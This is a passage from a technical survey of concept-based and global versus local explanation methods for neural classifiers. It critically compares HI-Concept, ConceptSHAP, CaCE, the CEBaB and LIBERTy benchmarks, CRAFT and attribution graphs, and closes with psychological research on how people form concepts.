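| IMDB, BERT | 95.84% | 92.97% | 0.06 | 8.99 |
| IMDB, T5 | 0.00% | 99.50% | 20.21 | 62.47 |
| IMDB, Llama-7B | 18.83% | 87.87% | 1.60 | 28.69 |
| AG-News, small transformer | 73.01% | 99.50% | 0.00 | 7.12 |
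| AG-News, BERT | 93.46% | 99.90% | 4.44 | 10.54 |
| AG-News, T5 | 0.00% | 99.46% | 0.01 | 72.37 |
| AG-News, Llama-7B | 17.01% | 81.52% | 2.83 | 27.79 |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the concepts. HI-Concept's changes are larger in every row, and its recovered accuracy is lower in only one. Recovered accuracy can be high even when the changes are very small. Principal component analysis recovered 95.15% of Llama's labels on IMDB, but removing a component changed that percentage by an average of only 0.03 points.

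The Llama results make the difference between the two methods look larger than it is. ConceptSHAP recovered only 17.01% of the labels on AG-News, so it had little accuracy to lose. As a share of the recovered accuracy, the average change was 17% for ConceptSHAP and 34% for HI-Concept, a factor of two instead of ten. The changes are also absolute values, so improvements count as impact. With T5 on IMDB, ConceptSHAP recovered no labels at all, so removing concepts must have improved the reconstruction to produce the change of 20.21 points.

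BERT allows a fairer comparison, because both methods recovered over 90% of its labels. On IMDB, ConceptSHAP's concepts had more effect than its 0.06-point change in accuracy suggests. Removing one changed the output probabilities by an average of 0.050, compared with 0.099 for HI-Concept, which had an accuracy change of 8.99 points. Accuracy changes only when a label flips, so it does not reflect a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 in the probability of a negative label.

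### What the removal test measures

HI-Concept's training rewards almost the same quantity that the test measures. The average change in probabilities is the causal loss without its minus sign, averaged over the test data. When Zhao and colleagues left out the causal loss for BERT on AG-News, the change in recovered accuracy fell from 10.54 to 2.95 points, below ConceptSHAP's 4.44, while recovered accuracy stayed at 99.9%. The causal loss therefore has its intended effect, including on new texts. But a high score is weak evidence that the concepts explain the model better, because training optimized them for high scores.

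A more serious problem is that the test removes concepts from a reconstruction of the activation, not from the text or the original activation. In the example with z and e, suppose the search finds only e, the word "hot". The network g then has to estimate z from e, and its best estimates are 0.9 when e is 1 and 0.1 when e is 0. Since the later layers output z, setting e to zero lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1. The test therefore gives "weather" an impact of 0.8, although the model does not use it. If the search also found z, g might rely less on e, but the test cannot show whether this has happened.

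The auto-encoding loss does not solve this problem, because it only compares activations when all the concept scores are present. When a score is missing, g can produce an activation unlike that of any real text. The results for T5 on AG-News suggest that this happens. When Zhao and colleagues added concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, recovered accuracy was 0% with up to five concepts, 50% with six and 99% with seven. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, so at 0% T5 was probably generating something other than a topic. A large drop in accuracy after removing a concept may therefore mean that the reconstruction no longer works, not that the model now predicts a different topic.

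Tests on artificial images give the method some further support. Zhao and colleagues introduced correlations between shapes that determined the labels and shapes that did not. As the correlation grew, HI-Concept's lead over ConceptSHAP rose from 3.3 to 6.2 points. However, this experiment used the same removal test. All experiments also used a single random seed, so the results do not show how much the scores vary between training runs.

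### Changing the input itself

Editing the input avoids the reconstruction problem, because the whole model then processes the changed version. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

This is the average treatment effect with the concept as the treatment. In a test of this measure, a network had to classify pictures of coloured bars as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. The network's average output differed by 0.21 between red and green bars, but only because more of the red bars were horizontal. Recolouring the bars had an effect of 0.00, so the network was ignoring colour. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 0.76. That score is a share of inputs,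 not an effect size, but it would lead most users to conclude wrongly that the network relied on colour.

When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect rose to 0.58. A network can thus learn to use a concept that only accompanies a label in the training data, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone when this has happened.

Recolouring bars is easy, but editing photographs of faces is harder, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce versions with and without features such as glasses. They acknowledge that this network can itself learn unwanted correlations, so an edit might change more than the intended concept. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts.

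### Restaurant reviews edited by people

People can make such edits to text by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowd workers to change what each review said about food, service, ambiance or noise, leaving the rest the same. For example, a worker might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or delete every mention of it. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labeled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five people rated each text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

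For a pair of texts that differ in one aspect, the effect on a model is the difference between its two outputs. Abraham and colleagues compared the average effects on BERT with the effects on human ratings. Turning a negative aspect into a positive one raised the rating by the following number of stars:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
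| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Food affects both people and BERT most, but service and ambiance affect BERT more than they affect people. An explanation of BERT should give the effects in the right-hand column, even though those in the left-hand column may seem more reasonable.

Researchers can also use the pairs to test explanation methods. Each method estimates how the model's output will change after an edit, and its error is the average distance between the estimated and actual changes. Abraham and colleagues measured this distance in three ways, one emphasizing the direction of the change, one its size, and one both.

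Most methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of changing the food in a review from good to bad, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects. It then takes the model's output for that review and subtracts the model's output for the original. Only two methods matched the baseline on any of the three measures.

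However, the baseline used information that TCAV and ConceptSHAP lacked, namely whether the edit made the food better or worse and the predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV received only the concept "food", so it had to give the same answer for opposite edits. The comparison shows that TCAV predicts the effect of an edit poorly, but not that its concept vectors are meaningless.

This kind of test is also hard to apply to concepts found by a search. Before anyone can edit "acting" out of a review, they have to know that a vector stands for acting. If the edit has no effect, either the model ignores the concept or the person has mislabeled the vector.

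### Benchmarks for large language models

CEBaB's texts are short, and its main experiments used BERT, so the results may not hold for large language models. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERTy*, a benchmark with longer texts and more concepts. They wrote rules for how the concepts influence one another, then had GPT-4o write a text for each set of concept values. For the edited version, they changed one concept, used the rules to update any others that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with everything else fixed. The three datasets have 1,317 pairs of texts about violence against nurses, 932 about diseases and 998 about job applications.

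Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1. Besides the error, they measured order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation puts two effects in the right order. Guessing would score about 0.5. For single texts, the best method scored 0.74 on average. It finds a similar text with the changed concept, as the CEBaB baseline does, but measures similarity with a network trained on the same task. A method that removes a concept from the activations scored 0.46, perhaps because the removal also damages related concepts.

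For global rankings of concepts, the same matching method scored 0.857, 0.877 and 0.783 on the three datasets, compared with 0.444, 0.333 and 0.448 for ConceptSHAP. The ConceptSHAP averages cover only three of the five models, but the gap is about as large for those three alone. With seven or eight concepts per dataset, each ranking has only 21 or 28 pairs, so scores slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance. Still, ConceptSHAP clearly failed to rank the concepts by their effects. The reason may be that completeness measures information rather than influence, but Toker and colleagues used concept vectors from TCAV, so poor vectors could also explain the failure.

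A difficulty with the benchmark is that its effects include indirect ones. In its rules for job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change their education in the new text. A model that ignored gender but relied on education would still show an effect of gender. This effect is useful for predicting what happens when gender changes in the benchmark's artificial world, but someone checking whether the model uses gender would want to hold education fixed, as CEBaB's editors tried to do with the aspects they weren't changing.

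This may also explain why the two benchmarks disagree. Toker and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking a language model to write the edited text worked better on CEBaB than matching did. On the new benchmark, this method reached an order-faithfulness of only 0.49. They argue that edits score well on CEBaB when they resemble human ones, whether or not they capture the true effects. But the editing model did not have the exact rules of the artificial world, whereas matching used texts that followed them. The result is therefore weak evidence against edits that change one concept and leave everything else alone.

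Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o responds weakly to race, gender and age, possibly because of training meant to reduce bias. This holds for job applications, where its sensitivity to all three was below the true effects in the rules. But for violence against nurses, its sensitivity to race was 0.724, the highest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.484.

Other researchers use edits to check the reasons language models give for their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) replaces or removes concepts in a question and estimates how much each one affects the model's answer. It then measures how well these effects correlate with how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. Because running many queries is slow and expensive, the method assumes that similar concepts within a dataset have effects of similar size. This assumption could fail for an unusual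 question, and the estimate would then reflect other questions more than that one.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about images. It edits the objects or properties that a model mentions in its explanation, then asks the question again. This can show that a cited reason makes no difference to the answer, but it cannot reveal influences that the explanation omits, because it edits only what the explanation mentions.

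## Moving between one prediction and the whole model

Researchers usually explain a whole model in terms of words by combining the word scores from many individual texts. They work in the opposite direction to explain a single prediction in terms of concepts, first finding concepts across a dataset and then looking for them in the one input.

### Averaging word scores

The simplest way to get a global explanation from word scores is to average each word's scores over many reviews, but the average can hide what the model does. With leave-one-out, "good" scores +2 in the review "good" and −1.5 in "not good". The mean is +0.25, which makes the word look almost irrelevant even though it strongly affects both predictions. The mean of the absolute values is 1.75, which keeps the size of the effect but loses its direction.

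Averaging separately over reviews with and without "not" would preserve both numbers, but someone has to know which contexts to separate. Switching to Shapley values doesn't help, because "good" already scores +0.25 in "not good".

Anyone combining scores also has to decide how much a word's frequency should count. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, study this problem with the Anchor algorithm. A word is an anchor for a prediction if the classifier very probably keeps its label when other words change at random and this word stays. For texts with a given predicted label, let A⁺(w) be the number of times word w is an anchor, and A⁻(w) the number of times it occurs without being one. Two earlier ways of scoring the word are

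√A⁺(w) and A⁺(w) / (A⁺(w) + A⁻(w))

The first favours common words, which become anchors by chance now and then, and the second favours rare ones. Mor and colleagues instead estimate how typical a word is of genuine anchors:

q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻

Here α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine, and the sums run over all words. In an invented example with only three words and α = 0.5, the scores are:

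| Word | A⁺ | A⁻ | √A⁺ | Share | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| "dull" | 60 | 20 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| a name that occurs once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Only q puts "dull" first.

Mor and colleagues test a list of top words by deleting the words from every text and measuring how far the probability of the label falls. For a model that detects spam among reviews of toys and games, their method produced a better list within seconds than summing or averaging did in ten minutes. One of the top words for spam was "Christmas". Speed matters because a global list requires a local explanation of every text, and the published version of Anchor took almost two days on 10,000 documents.

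### Keywords for each class

Word scores can also come from attention, the weights with which a network combines the activations of individual words into one for the whole text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, add up each word's weights over all training texts that the model assigns to a class. They then divide this sum by a constant, γ, plus the number of times the word occurs in the training data.

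The constant lowers the scores of rare words. With γ = 10, a word that occurs once with a weight of 0.5 scores 0.5/11, or about 0.05. A word that occurs 80 times with the same weight, always in texts of that class, scores 40/90, or about 0.44.

Shi and colleagues also build a network with several attention units, each of which gathers its own cluster of keywords. For sports news, one cluster might contain roles such as "player" and "coach", and another leagues such as "nba" and "nhl". This turns a list of words into something closer to a set of concepts.

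Shi and colleagues check the keywords by using the scores to build a simple classifier and comparing its labels with the model's. They call the relationships between keywords and labels causal, but this check does not involve changing any words to see how the model responds.

### Choosing representative reviews

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid averaging by showing the user a few texts with their LIME explanations. Their method, SP-LIME, chooses texts that together cover the words that matter most. Let Wᵢⱼ be the absolute score of word j in text i. The global importance of the word is

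Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and the coverage of a set V of texts is the sum of Iⱼ over all words that have a nonzero score in at least one text in V. Finding the best set of a given size is computationally hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

Suppose one explanation highlights "dull", "waste" and "plot", another highlights "dull" and "waste", and a third highlights "superb", all with scores of size 1. The importance is √2 for "dull" and "waste" and 1 for the other two words. SP-LIME picks the first text, which covers a total importance of 3.83. It then picks the third, because the first already covers both words highlighted in the second.

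This rule avoids repetition but can hide a change in the sign of a word's score. If the only texts are "good" and "not good", SP-LIME picks "not good" because it covers both words. The text "good" then adds no coverage, even though the word has the opposite effect in that text. A user who looks at only one explanation sees only the score that "good" has after "not".

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people to choose between two newsgroup classifiers. One had higher test accuracy but did worse on websites from outside the dataset. With 100 crowd workers per condition, people identified the classifier that did better on those websites more often from texts chosen by SP-LIME than from random ones. The experiment did not compare examples with a global list of words.

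### Building groups, rules and topics

An explanation can also cover a group of reviews, rather than a single review or the whole model. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) fits a linear explanation to each example and adds a penalty for differences between the explanations of related examples. With a penalty of zero, it produces LIME explanations. As the penalty grows, the explanations merge until one remains for the entire dataset. An intermediate level could explain "good" after "not" separately from "good" elsewhere, provided the penalty does not link those reviews.

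Local explanations can also take the form of rules. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) starts with a rule for each prediction, merges similar rules into a tree, and chooses a set that balances fidelity against the number and length of the rules. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) warns that fitting one simple model to everything instead can remove subtleties that users need when checking a complex model.

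Even a good set of rules can be too long to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) therefore stores the local explanations of an image classifier in a database and lets users ask questions such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model translates each question into a database query. For film reviews, a user could ask how often the word "good" counts against the film, which an average does not show.

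The main version of GLARE returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 test questions, and for 89.6% of questions on a second dataset with different objects. Spelling errors lowered the first figure to 79.6%. These tests measure whether the system interprets the question correctly, but not whether the stored explanations are faithful.

*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) builds a global explanation without first building local ones. It samples inputs from a table of features, records the model's labels, and turns each labelled input into a "document" whose words stand for the feature values and the label. A topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together, then extracts topics from these documents. The topics linked to a label explain that class, and the mixture of topics in a single input explains its prediction.

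For a loan model, one topic might combine low income with high debt, and another might describe an unstable work history. A single rejection could involve both. Once the topics existed, ProToMEx produced local explanations 30 to 40 times faster than SHAP or LIME. However, it repeats a feature value in the document according to how common the value is within a class, not how much it changes the output, so a topic may include values that have little influence.

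### Finding a model's concepts in one input

Working downward can address a weakness of word scores mentioned earlier, that they don't show which sense of a word the model used. Yu, Durrani and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, propose a method called LACOAT, which finds clusters of word uses across the training data and then assigns the important words of one input to them. It has four steps:

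1. Cluster: collect the activations of words in context and group similar ones. Yu and colleagues use up to 20 occurrences of each word and 400 clusters for sentiment.
2. Select: score the words of the new input with integrated gradients, and keep the highest-scoring ones that together make up half of the total.
3. Map: use a small classifier to assign the activation of each selected word to one of the clusters.
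4. Describe: show a language model the input and the contents of the cluster, and ask it what they have in common. It does not see the prediction or the correct label.

In a review that praises "a killer soundtrack", step 2 might select "killer", and step 3 could then assign it to a cluster of enthusiastic adjectives. In a plot summary, "killer" might instead belong with words for criminals. The clusters are global because they come from the whole training set, but the explanation covers only one review.

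The layer affects what the user sees. In one example, a negative sentence in which "worst" had the highest score, the word was in a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative, at the earliest layer. At the middle layer, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At the last layer, the most important token was a marker that represents the whole sentence, so the cluster contained similar sentences instead of words.

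In one example, BERT labelled a negative sentence positive. The sentence's cluster contained sentences with mixed sentiment, which hinted at the mistake. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction and moved the sentence to a cluster of negative opinions. This suggests that the clusters reflect something relevant to the output, but a single edit cannot establish that the model uses them.

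In step 3, one of the existing clusters has to be chosen, even if none fits well. In step 4, a language model can write a convincing description that misses what the activations share. In an evaluation with four annotators and 50 examples, the clusters helped people understand the predictions, but most ratings of the written descriptions were neutral. The descriptions helped mainly when the prediction was correct. For wrong predictions, the language model often wrote that there was no relationship, which annotators found unhelpful. These results may not carry over to current language models, which are much larger than BERT and the two similar models tested.

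### Linking global concepts to parts of an input

TCAV already contains a local explanation for every input, since its score counts how many local sensitivities are positive. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combines TCAV with integrated gradients to explain both single predictions and classes by concepts. The combination improved on TCAV's global explanations on data with known answers, perhaps partly because integrated gradients still work where the output is flat.

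Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, make the link between global and local more explicit for image classifiers. They take the images that a model assigns to one class, cut out many crops, and stack the crops' activations in a matrix A. They then look for two matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the strengths of the concepts in one crop. For a new image x, W stays the same, and only the image's own strengths u are unknown:

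minimize ½‖Φ(x) − uWᵀ‖² over u ≥ 0

The same concepts therefore explain both the class and the single image. CRAFT also traces the strength of each concept back to the pixels, producing a separate heatmap for each one. A network that labelled an image of an astronaut on the moon "shovel" relied on two concepts that Fel and colleagues interpret as dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling. An ordinary heatmap would show which pixels were important, but not that the network treated them as ski pants.

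To measure a concept's global importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and observes the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = (average variance of Y when only concept i varies) / (variance of Y when all concepts vary)

This measure includes interactions. In the earlier example, a remark is favourable if it has complimentary wording or sarcasm but not both, so the output is F = s + t − 2st. If s and t vary independently between 0 and 1, the average slope for each concept is zero, but each has an index of 1. The indices add up to 2 because each includes the full interaction, so they are not shares of the output.

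Fel and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from having both global and local explanations. Participants learned to predict a classifier's labels for new images, and a score of 1 matched the accuracy of people who saw no explanations. For huskies and wolves, the score was 1.38 with global concepts alone and 1.53 with local heatmaps added to show where the concepts appeared in each image. The heatmaps made little difference for leaves (1.12 without them and 1.15 with them), and neither version helped with two species of fox (0.88 and 0.87).

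### Models that produce both kinds of explanation

Some researchers build explanations into the classifier. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, add two layers to a text classifier and treat phrases from the sentence's grammatical structure as concepts. The local layer estimates what the classifier would predict without phrase j:

sⱼ = softmax(W(g(uⱼ) − g(u)) + b)

rⱼ = p(y) − sⱼ(y)

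Here uⱼ and u are the activations of the phrase and the whole sentence, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. W and b are learned, y is the predicted label, and p(y) is its probability for the full sentence. If p(y) is 0.9 and sⱼ(y) is 0.3, the phrase has a relevance of 0.6. This takes less computation than deleting the phrase and running the model again, but it may give a different answer.

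The other layer searches all phrases in the training data for the 5 or 10 whose vectors are most similar to the sentence's. For a restaurant review, the local layer might highlight "the good soup", while the second layer might retrieve "great food" and "excellent taste". Rajagopal and colleagues call this second explanation global because its phrases come from the whole training set. It is local by the definitions used here, because it explains one prediction and changes with the input.

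The added layers did not reduce accuracy much on any of the five datasets, and often raised it slightly. Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict sentiment from the explanations alone. It was 84% accurate with the local phrases, 90% with the full text, and more accurate still with the retrieved phrases. But the retrieved phrases can contain words that were not in the input, and the model is trained to retrieve phrases that predict the label. They could therefore reveal the label without showing how the model reached it.

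A newer approach writes the global explanation as a rulebook. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues use language models to draft and revise the rules from a classifier's mistakes. A large model applies the rules and writes out its reasoning, which a smaller model learns to imitate. The smaller model's written reasoning is the local explanation.

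In one case, a rule predicted that a cancer patient would return to hospital if the disease was unstable or under intensive treatment at discharge, except for stable patients who had not started treatment. One stable patient was awaiting biopsy results. The smaller model's reasoning for this patient matched the exception, and its prediction was correct.

However, the smaller model does not use the rulebook when it makes predictions, and further training is meant to take it beyond the rules. On the hospital task, the F1 score was 0.597 with the rulebook, 0.620 after imitation and 0.652 after further training. The rulebook may therefore describe the final model's starting point well but its current behavior less completely.

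### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, combines local and global explanation for models that generate text. It describes attribution graphs, which explain why a model favours a certain next token after one prompt. The nodes of a graph are mainly features, found in advance by training on many texts. The links between them apply only to that prompt.

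The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace some of the model's layers with transcoders, add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, and keep the attention weights fixed. The resulting substitute gives the same output as the original on this prompt. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

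effect of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how strongly feature s is active and wₛₜ is the weight of the path from s to t for this prompt. Removing the nodes and links that matter least makes the graph small enough to read.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, these led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment changed the original model's activations and confirmed a specific prediction, unlike a test that only deletes concepts from a reconstruction.

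A graph for one prompt is still a local explanation even if its features are global, because the paths that matter can differ in the next prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections that hold between features across all prompts, but found them hard to interpret, partly because many link features that are rarely active together. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

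Fixing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why the model attended to one token and not another. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score that determines attention between two tokens is an inner product, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. A graph can then show which pairs led the model to attend to a token.

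### How hard the explanations are to compute

Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones depends on the kind of explanation and the model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) calls a type of model more locally interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if the local version is strictly easier to compute than the global one, and more globally interpretable if the reverse is true. The paper compares difficulty using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them.

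*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* examines a kind of explanation for which the global version is easier to approximate. The explanation is a set K of at most k features. Its local relevance for an input x is the probability that the model gives x and a random input the same label, given that the two agree on K. Its global relevance is the average of this probability over all x.

Suppose a classifier labels a text positive only if it contains "good" and does not contain "not". Each word occurs in half of the texts, independently of the other.

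| Known words | Relevance for "not good" | Relevance over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "good" and "not" | 1 | 1 |

For the single text, learning that "good" is present lowers the relevance, because most texts are negative but only half of those with "good" are. The average relevance over all texts never falls when a feature is added to the set. When the features are independent, adding a feature to a set also raises this average at least as much as adding it to any subset of that set. A search for global explanations can use this property.

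The paper writes global relevance as

relevance(K) = (1 + E[f_K(x)²]) / 2

where the labels are +1 and −1, and f_K(x) is the average label over inputs that agree with x on K. Its algorithm breaks the model into terms that each depend on a set of features, estimates the large terms, discards features with little influence, and searches among the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the best relevance for k features. The guarantee requires that:

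- the model has two labels, and each feature has at most c possible values
- the features are independent, and every value has a positive probability
- the algorithm can choose inputs and obtain the model's labels for them

With d features, the running time is polynomial in d, (ck/ε)ᵏ and ln(1/δ), so it grows moderately with the number of features but very fast with k, the size of the explanation.

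Under comparable assumptions, finding the most relevant local explanation of a given size is intractable for neural networks. Finding the smallest one that is relevant enough is hard to approximate, even to within a factor of almost d. These results support the claim that the global problem is easier, but the comparison isn't exact, because the guarantee for global explanations concerns the best set of a fixed size, while the strongest hardness results for approximating local ones concern the smallest set.

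The paper summarizes earlier work by Bassan and colleagues, which found a similar contrast under a different assumption. If the distribution covers only a fixed number of examples, a greedy search finds a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, but no such approximation is possible for a local one. A greedy search adds whichever feature helps most at each step, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. On artificial functions with such features, a greedy search found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, and the new algorithm found it in all 130 of its runs.

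The advantage was much smaller on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but in the datasets reported in detail, the greedy search was never more than 0.018 short of the best relevance. For five features, the greedy search took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes. The tests used ε = 0.35, which gives a weak guarantee because global relevance is always between 0.5 and 1, though the actual results were far better than the guarantee required.

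With about 60 features, a run took several hours and the guarantee became trivial. A film-review classifier that treats each word as a feature has thousands of them, and the words in real reviews are not independent.

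## What psychology says about how people form concepts

The argument for explaining models by concepts depends partly on a claim about how people think. According to Yeh and colleagues, people often reason by "extracting similarities from numerous examples" and grouping the examples by resemblance. They cite *What some concepts might not be*, by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), and Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*.

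In their 2023 preprint, Zhao and colleagues gave "grouping words into topics" as their example of such reasoning for text. They cited Tenenbaum's 1998 paper, *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning*.

The version that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 leaves this claim out of its introduction. Instead, it follows Kim and colleagues' work on TCAV in describing two vector spaces. The vectors that span the model's space, E_m, correspond to input features, and those that span the human space, E_h, correspond to an unknown set of concepts that people understand. An explanation is then a function

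g: E_m → E_h

that translates from one to the other. This is a convenient way to set up the problem, but it is not evidence that people represent concepts as vectors or that a good translation exists.

### Typicality and odd numbers

Typicality is how good an example of its category something seems to be. Most people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found such differences in many everyday categories. People were also quicker to confirm that typical members belonged to a category. Many psychologists took this to mean that people have no strict definition of "bird" and instead judge how much an animal resembles other birds.

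Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman doubted that typicality could show this. They compared four everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) with four that seem to have clear definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure), in three experiments:

1. Participants rated how good an example of its category each item was. The ratings were graded for both kinds of category.
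2. Participants confirmed whether items belonged to a category. They were faster with typical members of both kinds.
3. New participants first said whether membership was a matter of degree. They judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but then gave their members graded ratings anyway.

A number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. This is as true of 447 as of 3, yet people tend to rate 3 as the better example of an odd number.

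Graded ratings therefore cannot show whether people group things by resemblance or by a rule. Let R mean that a category rests on resemblance, and G that its ratings are graded. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | G) / P(not R | G) = [P(G | R) / P(G | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)]

If graded ratings are almost certain either way, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, so seeing them hardly changes the odds.

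The paper that Yeh and colleagues cite thus undercuts a main source of evidence for their claim, though it does not show that the claim is false. People may well group fruit by resemblance. Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory that separates a concept from the procedure people use to identify its members. In this theory, resemblance could guide quick recognition even where a definition determines what belongs to the category. That gives Yeh and colleagues' claim some support, but only as an account of how people recognize members of a category.

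Armstrong and colleagues also argue that feature-based theories are too limited to describe mental categories in general. If they are right, a list of frequent words is unlikely to convey a whole concept to a reader.

Disagreement about membership is better evidence of loose boundaries than typicality ratings are. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to decide, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. Someone who knows the definition of an odd number would not change their answer about whether 447 is odd. But a definition with vague terms could also produce a blurred boundary, so this result does not prove that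 people rely on resemblance alone.

A textbook chapter, *Nature of Categories*, connects the two findings. The less an item resembles the most typical member of a category, the less typical it is, until people start to doubt that it belongs. The chapter gives the example of a rug, which is found in the home like a chair but is built and used differently from most furniture.

Themes in film reviews probably have borderline cases too. "She was wrong for the part" could be a complaint about acting or about casting. Two people might disagree about whether a concept labelled "acting" covers this phrase without either making a mistake. Anyone testing whether a label fits a cluster should first measure how often people agree with each other about the phrases in it.

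### Learning a concept from a few examples

Tenenbaum's 1998 paper is about how people learn a concept from a few positive examples. In its experiment, participants saw a few points from inside a hidden rectangle and guessed where the edges were. The paper is not about topics, and its focus on learning from a few examples also fits poorly with Yeh and colleagues' phrase "numerous examples".

The thesis applies the same idea to numbers. Someone sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to an unknown concept, and has to guess which others do. Let h be a hypothesis about the concept, |h| the count of numbers it contains, and X a set of n examples. If the examples are a random sample from the concept, then

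P(X | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ if h contains all n examples, and 0 otherwise

This is the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones make the examples more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with n. Multiplying by the prior, P(h), which is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, gives

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, which are all even and all powers of two. There are 50 even numbers from 2 to 100 but only 6 powers of two, so the four examples favour "powers of two" by a factor of (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, before taking priors into account. The third column of the table below assumes that these are the only two hypotheses and that "even numbers" was ten times as plausible as "powers of two" at the start.

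| Examples seen | Factor favouring "powers of two" | Probability that 10 belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 | 55% |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 13% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 | 1.7% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 | 0.2% |

After one example, 10 is still a reasonable guess, but after four it would be very surprising, because four even numbers picked at random would hardly ever all be powers of two.

Priors also stop the learner from choosing a concept that is too narrow. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so the same examples are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely under it as under "powers of two". Most people would still reject it, because it is unnatural and has a very low prior.

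The model can also produce judgments that look like resemblance. No simple rule picks out 16, 19, 20 and 23, but many ranges contain all four. To decide whether a new number y belongs, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it:

P(y belongs | X) = Σ P(h | X), over all h that contain y

The number 18 is in every range that contains the examples, 30 is only in wider ones, and 80 is only in very wide ones. The probability that a number belongs to the concept therefore falls with its distance from the examples. When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the same calculation produces a rule-like pattern instead, with a high probability for 32 and a low one for 10. Tenenbaum's model thus accounts for grouping by rules as well as by resemblance.

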